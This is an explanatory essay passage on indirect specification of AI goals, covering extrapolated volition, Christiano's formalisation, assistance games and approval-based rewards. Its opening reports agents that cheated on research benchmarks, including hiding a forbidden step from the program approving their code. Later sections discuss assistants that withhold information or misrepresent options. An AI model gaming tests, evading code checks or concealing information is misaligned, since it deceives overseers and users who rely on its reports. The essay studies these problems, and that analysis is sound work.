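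The researchers monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4%, or about 38, in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, others built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the program that had to approve their code. The true rate could be higher, since this figure counts only detected cheating.

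Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite Bowkis and colleagues but don't claim to have refuted them. They explain that they chose problems where benchmarks, not open-ended human judgement, determine whether a fix works. Their results show that agents can be very productive once people have built good tests, but give less reason to trust agents with problems that have no such tests. The deception benchmarks, for instance, penalise a model for stating under pressure something it knows to be false. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the kind of judgement needed to decide whether a model that does well on these benchmarks is honest in general.

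Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to study that judgement when the answer is known. Researchers could give non-experts a task that an expert can judge, and see whether AI assistance brings the non-experts closer to the expert's verdict. They could also give agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, and compare the agents' conclusions with what people found.

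## Can you specify a result by describing what you would approve if you knew more?

The dementia company could also ask for whichever compound its specialists would choose if they knew how every candidate had turned out. This is an indirect specification, in which the specifier names a judge or procedure and leaves the learner to work out the result. For example, a diner who can't read the menu may ask the waiter for whatever she would order if she could read it, and the waiter has to know something about her as well as the food.

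### A wish with no safe wording

Yudkowsky's story about a mother in a burning building comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), where the genie is a machine called the Outcome Pump. The pump uses a small time machine to reset time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can set how likely a reset is for each outcome. For example, if time resets after 99% of heads and 1% of tails, the odds of a coin toss become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The pump can't take instructions in English, so you identify your mother from a photograph and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air.

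The pump has a Regret Button, and pressing it makes a reset almost certain. But the pump can still produce a future in which a burning beam kills you before you reach the button. If you rule out explosions, your mother may fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky explains that the request sounds safe because people don't consider plans they would find appalling. Each exception you add records one more of your judgements, and you can't predict which judgements you will need.

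He concludes that the only safe genie is one that shares all your standards for judging a result. You could tell it, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", though it would hardly need to be told. The wish can be short because the genie already has all the complexity that the wish leaves out. The difficulty is then getting such a genie.

### What Fred would choose

Three years earlier, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had tried to describe what a system of this kind should do. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. In the terms used earlier, the helper follows Fred's request de dicto.

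Yudkowsky proposed that an AI acting for humanity as a whole should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It should act where these wishes strongly agree. The programmers don't have to know what the wishes are, because they write a program, the "initial dynamic", that estimates them from information about people's minds and the world.

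Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain to a person the estimate of what they would want if they knew more. At a short distance, the person would readily agree after an explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the estimate incomprehensible. Distance should weaken advice to do something much more than it weakens warnings. If our remote future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have, but a poor one to fill our lives with cheesecake. If the estimate becomes too uncertain or contradictory, the system should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

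### A number that nobody can calculate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. The reference page *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also discussed telling an AI to do whatever is morally right and leaving it to work out what that is.

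Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a goal precisely. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), the specifier gives a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which that brain reflects for centuries on what is good. The online discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation* adds that the model comes from brain scans and that the simulated person has unlimited computing power, which they can use to create colleagues and a pleasant place to work. The process outputs a number, U, which the AI tries to maximise. The AI can influence U because the simulated people can simulate the AI and base U on what it does.

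*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but far too large to find by counting. We still know that roughly one in 9 × 10^29 of the numbers in that range is prime. Similarly, the AI doesn't have to run the simulation to be fairly sure that a thoughtful person wouldn't give torture a high score.

One participant in the discussion objected by supposing that the definition replaced the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can practically recover them. With unlimited computing power, you could search for the scans that match the code, so the definition would still determine the same U. But an AI that couldn't break the code couldn't tell from the definition that torture scores badly. A specification can therefore define a goal exactly and still give the learner no usable guidance about it.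 The AI would have to get that guidance elsewhere, perhaps by asking the people who wrote the definition.

Christiano didn't consider his proposal an adequate solution. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

### Learning the goal from the person

Christiano's AI gets a fixed definition of its goal at the start, but the AI in an assistance game learns about the goal as it works. A person and an AI assistant share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The designers write down the goals the person might have, a starting probability for each, and how actions affect the world and what the person and the assistant each see.

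Suppose an assistant assumes that its user is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and that people pick the drink they prefer nine times in ten. If she picks tea, the probability that she prefers tea rises to 90%, and if she picks it again, to about 99%. These figures depend on the assumption about how people choose and on the list of possible goals. If the list includes only tea and coffee, the assistant will never learn that she would rather have water.

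Earlier analyses assumed that both players could see the whole situation. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) allows each to see only part of it, as when an evaluator rates work from a log. Training on ratings could then teach an agent to hide errors when installing CUDA. An assistance game can reward the opposite. In the paper's example, an assistant can try to install CUDA with logging on or off, and succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't, or do nothing, worth 0.

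Without a log, the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. With a log, she runs it only when CUDA works, which is worth 0.5 on average. The assistant has the same payoffs as she does, so it turns logging on and reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information, the pair can do as well as possible without the assistant withholding observations.

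### When a helpful assistant hides things

An assistant that knows something the user doesn't may have a reason to interfere with what she sees. Suppose six versions of CUDA are available and only two are compatible with her other software. She can see which are available, but only the assistant knows which are compatible. If its only way to communicate is to remove versions from her list, it should remove the four that won't work. Even if she then picks at random, she will succeed every time instead of one time in three. Each removal hides the fact that a version is available, but if she knows the assistant's rule, she learns more from the short list than from the full one.

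The assistant wouldn't have to hide anything if it could tell her which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove this for communication that is unlimited and takes no effort, but point out that real explanations take effort and people may misunderstand them.

An assistant may also misrepresent an option to find out what the user wants. In another example, the user cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only slightly about the brand. Both available machines have ordinary processors. The assistant could make one look like a graphics machine, see which she picks, and use what it learns when it books machines for her later. It would not need to do this if she could tell it her preferences.

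Human error gives it a further reason. Suppose one of two settings is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual says which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better, so to someone who reads the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose as in the Bradley–Terry formula, with expected values in place of scores. Multiplying each value by the chance that she picks the better setting gives these averages:

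manual: 0.5 × (1 × 0.731 + 7 × 0.999) ≈ 3.86

summary: 4 × 0.982 ≈ 3.93

The assistant therefore does better by giving her the summary. This depends on the assumption that people make more mistakes when little is at stake.

The assistant in these examples has exactly the same goal as the user, so a specifier can't conclude that a system has the wrong goal just because it withholds information. An assistant that removes incompatible versions and one that removes versions for its own purposes both produce a short list. Emmons and colleagues show that, as with ratings, the user can still form accurate beliefs if she knows how the assistant behaves, but people rarely know this.

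### Asking a language model what you would have wanted

Language models let a specifier state an indirect goal in one sentence. Trott (2024), in *Alignment*, suggested telling a very capable model to do what a particular person, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted you to do". The instruction refers to the person as they were before superintelligent AI existed, so the system gains nothing by manipulating them now. Trott expected smarter models to understand the intended meaning better.

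Trott's proposal steers the model through its prompt alone, so some commenters assumed the model only predicts text. They replied that such a model would write whatever was likely to follow the prompt on the internet. It would probably succeed if asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, because most published proofs are right. But if asked for the blueprints of a working fusion power plant, it would produce a plausible fabrication, because nobody yet knows how to build one. A better predictor would only imitate such fabrications more closely. The same reasoning applies to a description of a compound that prevents dementia.

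Developers now train models well beyond text prediction, and some of these models have solved mathematical problems whose solutions weren't in the literature. The objection therefore doesn't show that language models are limited to what their sources contain. But much of that training uses problems with checkable answers, and nobody has a set of correct answers about what a person would have wanted after long reflection.

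Another commenter distinguished three tasks: defining a goal, getting a machine to pursue it, and making the machine good at working out what the goal requires. Trott's sentence helps only with defining the goal.

### Approving steps instead of outcomes

The specifier could ask for actions she would approve rather than an outcome. Let U(w) be how good she would judge a whole world w to be, and U′(a) how good she would judge an action a to be. The usual kind of system chooses actions that lead to a high U(w), while a system given this goal chooses the action with the highest expected U′(a). Christiano leaves open in *Indirect decision theory* whether this approach is a satisfactory substitute.

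For the dementia company, the steps might be experiments that its specialists approve one at a time. The specialists can judge each experiment without waiting thirty years. Rewarding approved steps also removes some bad incentives. A system rewarded for high memory scores might coach patients on the test, but if it is rewarded for approved steps instead, it gains nothing from coaching unless the specialists approve it.

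The drawback is that good steps can look strange to the people judging them. Suppose the specialists rate a variation on a known drug 80 out of 100, and it has a 2% chance of leading to a compound that works. They rate an experiment on gut bacteria only 20 because they can't see why it would help, but it has a 10% chance. A system that follows their ratings will choose the known drug and give up four-fifths of the chance of success. Similarly, a chess coach who approved moves one at a time might have trained AlphaZero not to make the queen retreat that surprised grandmasters.

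The system could explain the strange experiment, but the specialists would then have to judge the explanation. Christiano has tried to define a better-informed kind of approval. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a person who spends a few days on a question with help from an oracle, which immediately gives that person's own considered judgement on any other question. The person could ask whether gut bacteria affect the brain, and the oracle's answer would rest on the answers to further questions. *Humans consulting HCH* describes a similar process, in which a person consults a machine that imitates the same person consulting the same kind of machine. It calls this model of a person's enlightened judgement "pretty problematic", but the best precise one so far. Neither process exists, so a system would have to predict what the process would approve, and nobody could run the process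 to check the prediction.

### Who chooses the judge?

An indirect specification replaces a question about the result with a question about the judge. If the company can't tell which compound is good, it may be no better at saying which idealised specialist is good. It could defer to a better-informed version of itself, but then it would have to specify that version, and so on. Even if its definition were right, it couldn't see whether the system had consulted this judge or a slightly different one. Yudkowsky himself remarks that you could call a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" even if it imagined Fred replaced with a potted plant and interpreted the plant's waving leaves.

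| Proposal | What the specifier writes down | What the learner works out |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A program for estimating what people would want | The wishes on which people would agree |
| Christiano's formalisation | Brain data, a way to turn it into a model, and an environment | The number the process would output |
| Assistance game | The possible goals, their probabilities and the rules of the game | Which goal the person has |
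| Trott's instruction | One English sentence and a person's name | What that person would have wanted |

Small choices in the second column could change the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the simulated brain should get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, but it may also be part of why they sympathise with others who suffer. Commenters on Christiano's proposal worried that someone shut away for years might answer out of spite or spend the time on entertainment. Someone conceded in reply that a person who discovered they were hypothetical might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. A commenter on Trott's proposal collected similar objections to coherent extrapolated volition, including that people's mood when they hear an argument can affect whether they trust it.

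One answer is that people can often recognise a good procedure even when they can't tell whether its result is right. A spectator who has no idea whether the defendant is guilty can still see that a judge who took a bribe shouldn't try the case. The company can likewise see that a randomised trial is a good way to find out whether a compound works. This answer is persuasive for trials because people have run many of them and seen how the findings held up. Nobody has that kind of experience with centuries of simulated reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that people have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years but have no strong intuitions about how long to run a simulation.

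Yudkowsky answers that a rough start may correct itself. The programmers don't have to get the initial dynamic exactly right, as long as it works well enough to find out what better dynamic people would want and then replace itself with that one. He accepts that this can't start from nothing, and that different reasonable starts might settle on different final versions.

A simple calculation shows how both could be true. To find a square root of 2, take a guess x, replace it with the average of x and 2/x, and repeat:

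1 → 1.5 → 1.4167 → 1.4142

3 → 1.8333 → 1.4621 → 1.4150 → 1.4142

−1 → −1.5 → −1.4167 → −1.4142

The guesses 1 and 3 lead to the same answer, but a negative guess leads just as smoothly to the negative root. To get the positive root, you have to know to start with a positive guess. Similarly, a judge who is content with their own values after long reflection hasn't shown that they started from the right ones.

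Some defenders don't think a single answer is necessary. One commenter on Trott's proposal would be happy with a random choice among the many futures that people would love. Another suggested extrapolating only moderately, to someone perhaps twice as smart who thinks for ten times as long, because the result is more likely to be stable. Both are sensible ways to make the task easier, but the specifier still needs a starting point that leads to a good future.

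The regress is much less serious when the judge lacks only facts. Any competent person who opened both boxes would tell Fred to take box B, so it hardly matters whom you ask. Much of what the dementia company wants to know is factual in this way.

### An indirect request for the dementia compound

The company could make this request: "Choose the compound that most of our five specialists would choose if they had seen the full results of a thirty-year placebo trial of every candidate. If they would reject every candidate, say so."

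The wording protects the company from an error in its original criterion. A compound could lower the share of people who have dementia at year thirty by killing those most at risk before they develop it. Specialists who saw the full results would notice the deaths and reject the compound, even if nobody at the company had thought of this.

To answer the request, the system has to do several things, and the company can check only some of them.

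| What the system has to do | What the company can check today | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | Whether it applies the request sensibly to invented cases | That it acts on this understanding |
| Predict the trial results | Its accuracy on old drugs with known long-term effects | Its accuracy on new compounds |
| Predict the specialists' verdict on those results | Whether it predicts their real verdicts on invented results | That they would judge the real results in the same way |
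| Report the compound it expects them to choose | Whether its stated reasons support its answer | That it isn't choosing an answer to please today's managers |

The company is mostly trusting the system to predict the results. The request at least tells the system to use its own best estimate of what will happen, which the company could not convey through approvals and rejections. But the system might rely on the judgment of the wrong people, such as specialists who had seen only six months of results. Testing it on old drugs that looked good early and failed later would reveal this mistake if the system made it with those drugs too. But a system that had read about those failures could get the old drugs right and still rely on early results for a new compound.

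Yudkowsky's rule about warnings suggests a cautious approach in which the company drops a compound if the system predicts that the specialists would reject it, and treats a predicted approval only as a reason to begin a trial. Doctors can watch for harm during the trial and stop it early if the approval was a mistake, although a compound that is harmless but ineffective might not be discovered until year thirty. But if the company wrongly drops a drug that works, it will probably never find out, because it won't have run a trial.
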